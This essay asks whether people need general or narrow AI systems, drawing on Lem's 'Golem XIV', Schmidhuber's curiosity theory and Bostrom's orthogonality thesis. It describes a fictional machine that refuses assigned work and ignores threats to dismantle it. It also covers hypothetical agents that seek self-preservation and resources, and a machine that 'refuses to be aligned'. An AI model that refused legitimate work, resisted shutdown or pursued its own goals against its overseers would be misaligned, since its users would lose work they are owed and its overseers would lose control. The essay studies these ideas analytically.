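# Do people's questions need a general intelligence, or are narrow AI systems enough?

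## The argument, its premises and its terms

A general AI system can take on, or learn, tasks across many unrelated domains. A narrow, or specialised, system does one kind of work, such as forecasting the weather or predicting the shapes of proteins, because its builders trained and tested it only for that. When an office worker asks a general system why a spreadsheet column no longer adds up, the same system could also attempt any problem in mathematics.

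On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's general system. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) reported that the proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that by the next day independent mathematicians had run it through several proof-checkers and found every step valid. Anthropic also sells Claude for office work. Its product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, which describes its most capable public model for technical work, lists financial analysis alongside the formalising of proofs. For most everyday work the company recommends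 Claude Opus 5.5, which is also a general system.

One argument holds that this arrangement is a mismatch. The idea is older than the systems it would now apply to. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem built a novel around a computer that stops doing its assigned work. The argument has the following steps.

1. The questions people want answered are a tiny share of the question space, meaning the set of all questions or tasks that anyone could pose, whether or not anybody wants the answers.
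2. Those wanted questions are dull to a general mind.
3. A mind does badly at what is dull to it, or refuses to do it.
4. Narrow systems can answer the wanted questions.
5. So narrow systems are what people need.

Kevin Kelly, a writer at *Wired*, came close to steps 4 and 5 in a passage reprinted in The Dish's *Artificial Obtuseness* (2014). He expected "special-purpose, narrowly focused software brains" to do most commercial AI work and, within ten years, to make up 99 per cent of the AI that people encountered, directly or indirectly. He added that this would not really be intelligence. Pseudo-intelligence is a convenient name for what he described, which is competent performance in a domain without open-ended thought. His forecast is hard to score because every route planner and spam filter counts as an indirect encounter, but he did not foresee that almost one billion people would use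 general systems in their daily lives (the count in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

The usual reply to the argument is that nobody knows the range of a general system, meaning the part of the question space it can think about at all. This doesn't affect step 1, because the questions people want answered are a small share of all possible questions, whatever any particular mind can do. It weakens step 2, which assumes that a general mind would find spreadsheets dull because it has a great deal else to think about that it would find better. If the mind's range ends just past what people ask, it can't reach most of those other questions and so can't prefer them. Step 3, on how dullness affects work, is not challenged but would then have nothing to apply to. Step 4 concerns other systems.

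This ignorance does not make step 2 false, because the range might be vast. A defender of general systems who claims not to know the range also cannot promise that such a mind would enjoy bookkeeping. But the defender can test a system on each question people want answered, without knowing the system's range.

The word "general" also doesn't settle how far the range extends. *Response to Blake Richards*, an essay answering a neuroscientist who doubts that artificial general intelligence is a coherent goal, distinguishes "general" meaning "not specific" from "general" meaning "universal", and claims only the former for AI. Kelly (2015) made a similar point about people in *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, writing that human intelligence fills "only a small corner" of the possible kinds, and that people call it general-purpose because it solves more kinds of problems than the other minds they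 have met.

### Range, interest and performance

Steps 1 to 3 move between a mind's range, interest and performance without distinguishing them. Range is what the mind can think about. Interest is a lasting tendency to choose some questions over others when free to choose, whether or not any feeling is involved. Performance is what the mind does when asked. For example, a mathematician can do long division and never chooses to, but gets it right when a child needs help with homework.

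The range of tasks a system can do does not determine its goals, at least in the systems people have built so far. *Response to Blake Richards* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. It learns chess when it is rewarded for winning at chess. If it were rewarded under the rules of suicide chess, where a player tries to lose pieces, the same learning procedure would produce a player with the opposite aim. AlphaZero is a narrow system, so extending the example to a general intelligence is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one for any system whose goals come from a reward that its developers set.

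A model's interest in a kind of task can also differ from its performance on it, and developers now measure the two separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 has a chapter on capabilities and, elsewhere, a section on task preferences, which are rankings of tasks inferred from a model's choices between pairs of them. Mythos 5 leaned further towards creative and narrative tasks than the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, and it also achieved record scores in coding and the life sciences. A model can therefore lean towards stories and still do very good work on something else, though Mythos 5 might have coded even better with a stronger leaning towards code.

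A finished proof is evidence about Claude's range and performance. Evidence about its interest would have to come from a record of what it picks when it has other options. The two are easy to confuse when a proof is described in the language of enjoyment, as in Alpöge's remark, quoted by Golden, that "Claude flew, and danced, and sparkled near that finish line".

Step 3 also groups refusal with careless work, though they affect a user differently. The office worker can see a refusal and take the spreadsheet elsewhere, but careless work may go unnoticed until somebody relies on the total.

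### Whether narrow systems would be enough

The claim that narrow systems can answer the questions people want answered does not depend on whether general systems would be bored. Even if general systems did every errand gladly and well, programs that screen tissue samples for cancer would work as they did before. *On Artificial General Intelligence*, a forum post that defends task-specific AI, uses the examples of cancer screening and protein folding. It argues that both succeed because the tasks are clear enough for developers to tell success from failure, so they can train a system and keep checking it. The post adds that a general system would not share people's sense of what is important, which is similar to step 2, but the explanation from clear tasks does not depend on this.

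Conversely, general minds might be as bored and unreliable as steps 1 to 3 suggest and narrow systems might still fall short, because much of what people want does not belong to a single domain. Williams wonders whether models that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics might struggle to plan a wedding. Planning one involves a budget, a catering contract, tactful letters and a seating plan that separates relatives who do not get along. If no narrow system covered that mix of tasks and every general one did it badly, people would have to do the planning themselves and step 5 would be false.

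Even if we grant step 4, "narrow systems are enough" is a weaker claim than "narrow systems are what people need". A commenter under *On Artificial General Intelligence* notes that general systems have advantages, such as needing less task-specific data. *Response to Blake Richards* goes further and questions the choice between general and narrow systems. It argues that a system as general as a competent person, if asked to fold proteins, would download AlphaFold, the narrow program for that job, or, if AlphaFold did not exist, would read the literature and start working out how to invent it. On this view, general systems are a source of narrow ones. Preferring the narrow system outright would require comparing the two on accuracy, cost and safety, which steps 1 to 4 do not do.

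### Breadth and freedom to act

The border between narrow and general AI is not sharp. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes and then criticises the usual account, in which narrow AI performs a fixed set of tasks, artificial general intelligence (AGI) responds flexibly across many domains at about the human level, and superintelligence exceeds people in nearly all of them. Human ability is a poor standard for generality because, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues, people differ enormously in schooling, culture and access to tools, there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them, and humans would not meet a formal definition of generality anyway.

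Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on an article which concedes that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary, but points out that humans clearly have it and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't. For cases in between, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose a scale from 0 to 5 in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. A system that masters one game scores 1, mastery of a family of related tasks scores 2, success across domains that call on different abilities scores 3, and only a system that can do every human cognitive task scores 5. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they were reacting to an earlier scheme with only two levels of breadth. A scale with more levels is better suited to systems like AlphaFold 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes it as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to predict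 how proteins interact or to design small ring-shaped ones. But all of that work is within biochemistry, so for the question of what people need, AlphaFold 3 is a narrow system.

How freely a system acts is a different property from how many domains it covers. A tool computes and reports an answer and leaves action to a person, while an agent chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. Both kinds exist in narrow and general forms. Researchers argued through the 2010s over whether tools would be enough. Developers often turn a tool into an agent without changing the underlying model, by connecting it to a memory, a web browser and a computer interface and adding code that lets it plan over many steps. Engineers call these attachments "tools" as well.

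| | Reports an answer and leaves action to a person | Chooses and carries out actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence | A Waymo self-driving car |
| **General** | ChatGPT-3.5 as a plain chat service | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with control of a browser |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate autonomy from 0 to 5, and their ratings show that it is only loosely related to generality. They give the Waymo car 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, which can discuss almost anything but needs a person to start every exchange, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. Some definitions of AGI still require both properties. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists several definitions, including OpenAI's, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".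 *Keep the Future Human* (2023) treats autonomy, generality and intelligence, in the sense of competence, as three properties that a system can have in any combination, and reserves the term AGI for systems with a high degree of all three.

The distinction matters for step 3 because a system shows its interests through its choices. A chat service that answers whatever it is asked can do little to act on a preference except answer poorly or decline, whereas an agent with days to work and an allotment of computing time has many more options. Anyone who worries that a general system will stray from its work could therefore keep the system general and limit its freedom, rather than use a narrow one.

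### What "incommensurable" could mean

In a stronger version of step 2, what is useful to people and what would engage a general mind are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common measure. Taken literally, this means there is no scale for ranking a repaired spreadsheet against a theorem. But something is dull only if it ranks low on such a scale, so the literal reading removes the premise it was meant to reinforce.

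The word might instead mean that the two sets of questions do not overlap at all. A single question in both sets would refute that, and the Riemann hypothesis is a good candidate. People certainly wanted an answer to it, since the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a $1 million prize for solving it in 2000, and deep abstract problems seem as likely as any to engage a general mind.

Or it might mean only that people and a general mind would rank the same questions differently by how appealing they find them. This is by far the most plausible reading, but it is too weak to support step 3, because colleagues differ in the same way and still help each other with tasks they find unappealing. Step 3 would also need evidence that a system performs worse on the tasks it ranks lower.

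### How developers train general models

Today's general language models acquire their abilities in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, developers have a neural network, a web of simple connected units, predict the next piece of text across a vast amount of writing, much of it from the internet. When the network makes errors, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections, called weights, to improve later predictions. Data alone always fit more than one pattern, so a learner also needs assumptions that lead it to prefer some explanations over others. These assumptions are called its inductive bias. Predicting the next line of a recipe or a proof well requires some grasp of cooking or logic. The commenter who defended generality under *On Artificial General Intelligence* cites GPT-3, an early OpenAI model trained only to predict the next word, which could then translate, correct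 spelling and play chess.

Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers may first train the model further on selected examples from the domain they care about. They then use reinforcement learning: the model produces outputs, a signal rewards good ones and penalises bad ones, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The signal comes from human preferences for conversation, and can come from automatic checks that the answer is correct for mathematics and code. Anthropic pre-trained Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on public web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models, then post-trained them to be assistants that should behave according to a set of written values, Claude's constitution.

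Both stages of training pull a model towards human concerns. People wrote much of the text, generally about things that mattered to them, and developers decide which tasks earn reward. A model trained this way has had little chance to develop a preference for questions far from those people ask, which counts against step 2 for current systems. This isn't decisive, because reward acts on what a model does when asked, and a model could keep doing what it was asked while pursuing other questions in any free choices it had.

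## 1973–1981: Stanisław Lem's computer that drops its assigned work

In *Imaginary Magnitude* (1973), a collection of introductions to books that do not exist, Lem published the first part of a story about a military computer that refuses to plan wars. The complete text, "Golem XIV", followed as a book in 1981. It has little plot and consists of fictional documents: a foreword by the MIT researcher Irving Creve, a reply on behalf of the machine's builders, rules for visitors, two lectures by the machine and an afterword. The afterword and the second lecture, in which the machine explains itself, date from 1981.

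Creve's foreword describes an arms race in strategic thought. American forces already have computers for narrow jobs, such as finding targets and processing satellite observations. Their planners want one machine that can weigh military, economic and political data together and keep the United States ahead of every rival. By 2020 a model called Golem VI commands the manoeuvres of the Atlantic alliance and defeats an imaginary enemy led by the best West Point graduates, but the Pentagon wants something better. Golem XII measures a general's IQ and then refuses to work with him. When the annual plans for nuclear attack are due, Golem XIV announces that it has no interest in Pentagon doctrine or in America's position in the world, and it doesn't give way when its makers threaten to dismantle it.

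The builders' last hope is a newly designed machine called Honest Annie, short for "annihilator". After nine months of education, it stops replying to anyone. Another prototype tells a congressional hearing that geopolitical problems are nothing compared with ontological ones, which concern what exists and why. The programme has cost $276 billion and produced what Creve calls "a set of luminal philosophers", luminal because they compute with light. The Pentagon lends Golem XIV and Honest Annie to MIT permanently, and Golem lectures there for several years before it too falls silent.

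### The people Golem still talks to

Golem still works with people. According to the rules for visitors, its 90 outlets let it collaborate with many groups of specialists while it holds a discussion and works on its own problems. It vets the guest list for each session, admits some people only if they keep quiet, and will not disclose its criteria. Creve reports that even the greatest mathematical gift does not interest it. It prefers people whose talent crosses disciplines, and it has correctly predicted what some unknown young scientists would achieve. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes this passage in *How did Stanislaw Lem imagine advanced computer intelligence?* and recommends the story for its picture of how an AGI is likely to behave. That picture poorly fits the general systems now on sale, which answer anyone with an account.

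Creve and his colleague Richard Popp disagree about Golem's interest in people. Popp thinks it has none because it knows it can learn nothing essential from them. Creve thinks it is very interested in what people have in common as a species, but hardly at all in how they differ from one another. Both men consider only what Golem could learn from people, not whether it might want something for them.

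Lem's Golem is a general mind that still gives excellent answers when it is bored and barely engaged. Creve compares it in this state to a patient adult mechanically answering a boring child, and adds that even then it towers over its listeners, like the Alps instead of the Himalayas. A panel in the conference room shows how much of the machine is attending, usually between a tenth and a hundredth, and under the rules, visitors are not to judge the intellectual level of its remarks by this figure. The story that best illustrates the argument therefore supports the part of step 3 about refusing dull work, but not the part about doing it badly.

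### Why it refuses

Creve's explanation is that practically all human motives are alien to Golem, so applied science and questions of power do not concern it. Golem gives a different reason in the second lecture, saying that it declined to plan wars because the strategy was futile, not because it hated evil. A human general with no interest in philosophy could reach the same conclusion, and so could a machine that cared only about American security. On this account, Golem considered the question people had asked and gave an answer they did not like, so its refusal is not evidence that the question was dull.

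An expert witness at the official inquiry blames intelligence itself, saying that the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave. Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, quotes this line and reads the story as one in which builders try to instil values in a machine and the machine "refuses to be aligned". The values were reasons of state, the principles of the US Constitution and obedience to the president, set as deep in the machine as bodily urges are in people. A dissenting professor had warned that a computer might still cross a threshold beyond which it could question every principle it had been given.

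This explanation depends on whether a machine can revise its own aims. Creve compares early computers to insects, which cannot question their programming, and later ones to people, who can. Golem has rebuilt itself repeatedly. Breadth of knowledge is a separate property, since a system that knew only about submarines would be just as unreliable if it could reject its orders. A system that knew about everything would still follow its orders if it had no means or wish to change them. The story therefore supports the case for narrow systems less than it first seems to.

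### Curiosity and nothing else

In a comment on Lem.pl, his official website, Lem recalled concluding while he wrote the lecture that a brain can be separated from a personality, and that simulating a particular character would constrain Golem's mind. Golem likewise regards a fixed personality as a defect that ties an intelligence to a narrow range of issues. It can take on any personality and imitate any emotion, and does so to make itself understood. According to Creve, the one trait it shares with people is curiosity, which is "purely intellectual" and impossible to restrain or destroy.

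Even a mind without a personality needs some way of ranking what it might do next. Golem says it is dispassionate but not impartial, because it makes choices. Lem gave it curiosity to choose by and almost no other motive, and its indifference to war plans follows from that, not from its intelligence. A much stupider machine with the same single motive would also drop a war plan once it could learn nothing more from the plan. An equally brilliant machine that wanted above all to outwit Moscow would have kept working on war plans. Philosophers and computer scientists later argued more generally that goals are independent of intelligence, and others built formal theories of curiosity.

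Golem argues that it is left with curiosity because it has no irrevocable tasks, no heritage to treasure, no feelings and no sensual pleasures. It concludes that it can only be "a philosopher on the attack". This argument works only if curiosity needs no source of its own, since a mind without any motives would have no more reason to do philosophy than logistics.

Golem's dismissal of love has a similar gap. Golem says that evolution uses feelings to steer creatures towards ends they do not understand, and that it has no use for love now that it knows this. But curiosity presumably helped animals and people to survive as well, so the same discovery ought to discredit curiosity. If high intelligence ends loyalty to the president, Lem needs to explain why it does not also end the urge to investigate, and he does not.

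It is uncertain how far Lem meant all this as a prediction. In *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts*, an interview with Csicsery-Ronay (1986), he said that he put "some faith" in Golem's ideas because one could extrapolate them from real successes in computer science and cybernetics. He also wanted readers to take them with a grain of salt, because Golem was only supposing and he was only making suppositions about its suppositions. On Lem.pl he rejected Golem's view that human emotions are redundant, and said that readers should take Golem's parting from humanity with tongue in cheek.

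### Adding a wish to help

The missing motive, care for people, can decide which task a machine chooses. Suppose a machine scores each task by what it would learn, plus *w* times the good the task would do people, where *w* measures how much it cares about them. If proving a deep theorem is worth 10 for learning and 1 for people, and repairing a spreadsheet is worth 0 for learning and 5 for people, the machine prefers the spreadsheet only when *w* is above 2.5.

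- With *w* = 0, which is roughly Golem's case, the theorem wins by 10 to 0.
- With *w* = 3, the spreadsheet wins by 15 to 13, though it is exactly as uninstructive as before.

Greater intelligence can reverse the result. If the machine becomes able to attempt a theorem worth 100 for learning, the theorem scores higher again, by 103 to 15, and *w* would have to exceed 25 for the spreadsheet to come first. A machine with more to think about gives up more thinking for each errand. This is a better case for the argument than anything Golem says, because it does not require the machine to be indifferent to people.

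But the sum applies only if the machine must choose one task or the other, and Golem rarely has to. It can compose an hour-long speech in a few seconds and store it for delivery. If the spreadsheet took a thousandth of the machine's capacity, and progress on the theorem slowed in proportion, the machine would lose only about 0.1 of learning, and any *w* above roughly 0.02 would be enough for it to do the spreadsheet. So a large mind that wanted even slightly to help would do people's bookkeeping in the background.

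In the second lecture Golem claims to want to help people. It imagines a child asking why it does not rush to mankind's assistance, and replies that it has already helped, by telling people how they might change themselves. This does not fit well with Creve's portrait of Golem, and since the help was a lecture, Golem might have given it out of interest anyway. But Golem also explains why it helps only in this way. If it neutralised every nuclear weapon, people would go back to older ones. If it banned those too, they could turn to genetic weapons that damage a nation's descendants for generations before anyone suspects an attack. Banning genetic engineering would mean giving up cures and better harvests. Other discoveries would bring the same danger, until Golem had to shut down science altogether. It concludes that changing the world will not save people unless they change themselves.

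So a machine that wanted to help could still turn down a job because it disagreed with its employers about what would do good. That possibility is serious when the job is a nuclear war plan, but remote in most office work. When Csicsery-Ronay asked Lem why love was missing from his later books, Lem answered that people can love only a few others, and that "love of humanity" is an abstraction with no force against the world's problems. But helping doesn't require either kind of love. An accountant can want a client's books to balance without loving the client or humanity.

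### Honest Annie

Golem tells people that it finds many of their concerns minor, but Honest Annie tells them nothing. Its silence might mean that people bore it, that it has broken down, or that it has thoughts it cannot put into any human language. The authorities in the story first suspect that its builders have sabotaged it.

Golem believes that minds grow through a series of barriers and that Annie has passed one more than it has. It also says that when one mind is vastly stronger than another, it can't convey anything important without simplifying away the meaning, so it tends to fall silent. A mind in that position might still care a great deal about the people it had stopped talking to. Even Golem, which has managed some contact with Annie, learns no more from Annie's statements than it could have guessed.

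Using the two machines together to argue for narrow systems requires care, because if a superior mind's thoughts are unknowable, nobody can know that it finds human questions dull. A silent machine is still useless to somebody who needs a spreadsheet repaired, whatever the reason for its silence. Later writers separately took up the question of whether people could ever work out what another mind is able to think about.

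Golem ends up in the same condition. One night at 2:10 it draws 90 per cent of its permitted power for nine minutes and never speaks again. Investigators find damage inside it that most of them consider deliberate. Popp, who writes the afterword, does not believe it killed itself, but he cannot say whether it reached some higher state or failed in the attempt.

### Later reasons for losing interest

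John Horgan's essay *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, in Scientific American, adds a reason that Lem did not use. Films usually give artificial minds a desire for power, freedom or love, but Horgan points out that these are social goals, which would be pointless if all machines merged into a single mind with nobody else to deal with. He collects guesses about what such a mind would do. The novelist Olaf Stapledon thought it would create universes as works of art, and the physicist Freeman Dyson thought it would pursue knowledge for ever. Horgan's own guess, which he admits was drug-inspired, is that it would puzzle over its own origin. Stapledon's and Dyson's guesses resemble their own work, which suggests that each was extending his own interests. But a machine with users is not alone, so Horgan's reason does not apply to it.

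Dyson expected the search to last because he thought knowledge was infinite. Harris (2015), in *How Quickly Will Superintelligences Get Bored?*, suspects that it is finite. He guesses that a machine 10 to 25 times as intelligent as a person would understand the universe and become bored, and that it might then contemplate reality or switch itself off. Lem's Golem, by contrast, neglects human affairs because it has so much else to think about. Once Harris's machine had run out of things to think about, people's questions would face little competition for its attention, and they would keep arriving. A reader commenting on the essay objects that an AI could reprogram itself not to be bored. That is possible, but the AI would need a motive, such as wanting to remain useful.

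In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), an operating system falls in love with its user but still leaves him, partly because it now thinks so fast that the gaps between his words seem almost endless. Thinking that fast need not make a machine leave, since Golem fills such gaps with other work. In Iain M. Banks's novels, the minds that run the spaceships also have time to spare, and they use it to design imaginary universes while still flying the ships.

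## 1991–2012: Does intelligence bring interests of its own?

Lem gave Golem curiosity without explaining how a machine would acquire it. About a decade later, the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber began to build learning programs whose curiosity follows a formula. He explains the theory in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) and in a journal overview, *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (2010). If every good learner is curious in his sense, step 2 of the argument has some support, because a system learns little from answering a routine request. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a mind could be extremely intelligent without valuing novelty or knowledge for its own sake.

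### Curiosity as compression progress

Schmidhuber treats understanding as a kind of data compression. Newton's law of gravity fits into a short piece of code, and a computer that has the code can store many observations of falling apples in fewer bits, since it needs to record only what the law gets wrong. His agents have a compressor, which keeps looking for shorter ways to encode everything the agent has observed and done, and a controller, which chooses actions. Each time the compressor improves, the controller receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved:

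reward = *C*(old, *h*) − *C*(new, *h*)

Here *h* is the agent's history so far, "old" and "new" are the compressor before and after it learns something, and *C* is the number of bits each version needs to encode *h*. Both versions have to encode the same history, because otherwise the count would change whenever new data arrived.

Suppose the agent can look at a screen with a learnable pattern or at a screen of pure noise, and each takes 100 bits to encode at first.

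| Visit | Bits for the pattern | Reward | Bits for the noise | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 50 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 49 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

The agent abandons the noise because it never gets any reward from it, and abandons the pattern once it expects more reward from something else than the last bit or so. By the fourth visit the pattern has yielded a total reward of 51. That total can never exceed 100 minus the length of the pattern's shortest possible description, so the reward from any fixed pattern eventually runs out. Schmidhuber's own examples of boring data are a dark room, which an agent can soon predict completely, and a screen of white noise, which it can never predict.

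His first version, from 1990, rewarded the agent for the size of its prediction errors. If we measure error by the bits in the table, the agent would get a reward of 100 every time it visited the noise, while its reward for visiting the pattern fell to 49, so it would watch the noise forever. In 1991 he began to reward improvement in the agent's predictions instead.

What interests such an agent depends on what it already knows and how it learns. The digits of pi look random to a program that only gathers statistics on which digits follow which, so it gets no reward from them. But a short program can generate them all, and a learner that could discover that program would get an enormous reward. Schmidhuber thinks people work in a similar way, and that this is why Schönberg's twelve-tone music appeals more to listeners who have studied it. His evidence about people in the 2008 paper is mostly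 anecdotal. For example, he noticed himself grinning in the mirror whenever he got better at juggling. He proposed experiments to check whether people enjoy something most when their predictions about it are improving fastest.

### A curious machine and an expense sheet

Adding up a month's expenses is boring on both counts. The machine has already mastered addition, and the amounts are close to noise, since no rule would have predicted a taxi fare of £23.40. If compression progress were its only reward, it would drop the job, much as Golem dropped the war plans. Working out why a column no longer adds up might hold its interest for longer, at least until it had seen the same error a few dozen times.

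But Schmidhuber proposes curiosity as just one of a working machine's motives. He writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems that somebody else gives them, and his full reward combines an external part with the curiosity part, for instance by adding them. Suppose a finished expense sheet earns 5 each time, on the same scale as the table. The agent first collects the 40 and the 10 from the pattern, finds a reward of only 1 left there, and turns to the expenses, so curiosity delays the work but doesn't prevent it. An endless supply of new patterns worth 10 each would prevent it, but the developers could then raise the reward for an expense sheet to 11. Elsewhere in the paper he describes a stricter priority, in which the controller looks for novelty only when there is no external reward or no known way to get more of it.

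Schmidhuber expects curious machines to lose interest in people eventually. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he predicts that they will be fascinated by people as long as they don't understand life and civilisation, but will be much more interested in one another in the long run. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he compares them to anybody who "loses interest in things he understands". He doesn't say how many years this would take. On his theory, their interest should last as long as people keep doing things that machines can learn to predict but haven't yet, and people produce new books and businesses every day.

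A machine's interest in people also doesn't mean it will work for them, just as an entomologist can study ants for forty years without helping them. A machine fascinated by people might study the clerk and ignore the expenses, and it might still do the expenses for the external reward after it had understood people completely.

Schmidhuber (2024) gives step 2 further support in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*. He says that AIs without the freedom to set their own goals will not become as smart as those that have it. He expects the self-directed ones to solve many problems that interest humanity and then move on to projects in space that people cannot follow. If he is right, the most capable systems will also be the most likely to leave human problems for their own projects. Yet developers chose the tasks Claude was rewarded for in training, and Alpöge still used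 it to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Golden and Williams reported. This shows that a system can become extremely capable on goals that other people set. It doesn't refute Schmidhuber, because his claim is a comparison, and testing it would take a self-directed system trained on a similar scale.

### Bostrom's two axes

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He lists scientific curiosity among the values we cannot simply assume a superintelligence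 would have.

Bostrom's main reason is that a search for good plans can serve any goal, much as a route planner can find the way to a hospital or a casino. He also draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. A bookkeeper who knows the accounts are wrong may leave them alone because she does not care. If Hume was right, a mind could learn everything without acquiring a new goal. Bostrom thinks the thesis would hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivating belief, or it might become highly intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. Its workings might even be so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires.

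Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. His thesis is also limited to which minds are possible. He adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligent part.

So a brilliant mind could want nothing except balanced books, or it could prefer any other task to bookkeeping. Great intelligence therefore doesn't imply boredom with bookkeeping. It doesn't imply willingness to help either, so this argument gives defenders of general systems no reassurance.

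### Goals that might come with reasoning

Bostrom argues that an agent could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty lets a fully rational being grasp moral facts and act on them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This exception may well be irrational, but the man could still be superb at planning. Many people suspect that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see which goals are worth having. *General purpose intelligence*, a longer defence of Bostrom's thesis, is aimed at philosophers who assume that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality.

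This answer relies on a narrow meaning of "intelligence". The philosophers Müller and Cannon object that the case for AI as a threat to human existence needs a broader meaning, under which they think the orthogonality thesis is false (one of them introduces their paper in the forum post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*). A mind that can take on any question can presumably ask whether its own goals are worth pursuing. This is a fair challenge, since step 2 is about minds with a very wide range. But the answer may not change what the mind wants, just as people often conclude that they should care more about something and still don't.

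The moral version of the objection would also give step 2 only weak support. If reasoning did lead every powerful mind to the right morality, that morality would probably include some concern for people, which would be a reason to do their expenses. The mind might still put more urgent good works first, but not because it found the expenses dull.

Another objection is that an agent's goals are not fully separable from its beliefs. A machine built to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning wood, would need a new goal after it learned about oxygen. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024) takes a position between orthogonality and its opposite, which she formulates as the claim that final goals converge to a point as intelligence increases. Her main criticism of that claim is that formal accounts of ideal reasoning specify how an agent should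 revise its probabilities and choose actions to suit its goals, but work equally well whatever those goals are.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that intelligence does not guarantee human values, but rejects the assumption that a "dumb target" such as making paperclips would stay stable under open-ended reflection. Bostrom had already argued that it might, because an agent deciding whether to change its final goal would judge the change by its current goal, and an agent that gave up the goal of making paperclips would make fewer of them. He concedes that an agent may sometimes have grounds to change its goal, for example to convince others that it will keep its promises. Even if reflection usually does shift goals, step 2 needs a further argument that they would shift towards abstract problems and away from errands.

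Bostrom thinks intelligence brings some interests with it, but only as means to other goals. An agent with almost any long-term goal has reason to keep itself running, improve its thinking, acquire resources and gather information. In the standard model, the value of a piece of information is how much it improves the expected result of the agent's best decision. A fact that will never affect the agent's decisions is therefore worth nothing to it. A machine whose only goal was to balance the books would study tax law and ignore prime numbers unless they helped with the books. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then fixes itself there permanently and digests part of its own brain.

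Such a machine could cause a different problem by taking its task too far. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, makes them, and then keeps acquiring resources to check again and again that it has made them correctly. This risk is at least as good a reason as boredom for limiting what a powerful system can do.

### Boredom as a feeling and as a rule

People use "boredom" for an unpleasant feeling, but it can also describe a rule for when to stop doing something familiar and explore. The feeling spoils dull work by making a person's attention drift, whereas the rule only decides what a system tries next. A program could follow such a rule without feeling anything, and the rule alone would not make the program careless with its current task.

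*In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) suggests that an activity becomes boring when it stops teaching a person anything new, which is close to Schmidhuber's theory. Yudkowsky adds that people make exceptions, since nobody wants to grow tired of breathing or of changing their beliefs in the light of evidence. In his view, evolution gave people boredom because exploring was useful to their ancestors, and people now want novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex when they are using birth control. Another mind might have no such desire. He gives the example of a machine that wants only paperclips, which would put some effort into finding better methods, repeat the best one found so far, and search less as the search turned up less.

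A machine could explore without valuing novelty. Suppose it makes 100 paperclips an hour and thinks of a new method that is equally likely to make 110 or 40. Testing the method for an hour would yield 75 paperclips on average, a loss of 25. Half the time the new method would prove better and add 10 an hour from then on, for an average gain of 5 an hour. The test is worth running only if more than five hours of work remain after it. The machine would then use the faster method for the rest of the work, and repetition would give it no reason to stop.

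Commenters under *In Praise of Boredom* questioned the human side of the comparison. One pointed out that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way for years if it brings them money and status. Another suggested that video game players don't tire of making Mario jump, because the jump is only a means to something else. Both remarks weaken step 2. If people, who do get bored, can tolerate repetition that serves a purpose, a system that wanted to be useful might tolerate working on an expense sheet.

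### Whether a capable learner needs the rule

A learner that chooses its own actions needs some rule for exploring. Without one, it would settle on the first method that worked and never find better ones. Schmidhuber argued for building in curiosity because external rewards are often rare, and an agent that waits for them may learn almost nothing. He reported experiments in which curiosity rewards could help an agent collect external rewards faster. But he also wrote that the most general learning machines could, in principle, find out whether curiosity was useful in their surroundings. He recommended building it in to save computing time, setting aside the possibility that it might do harm. On the podcast he said that curiosity should be just a by-product of general problem-solving. His view is close to Bostrom's, since both treat learning as a means that a designer may choose to make an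 end in itself.

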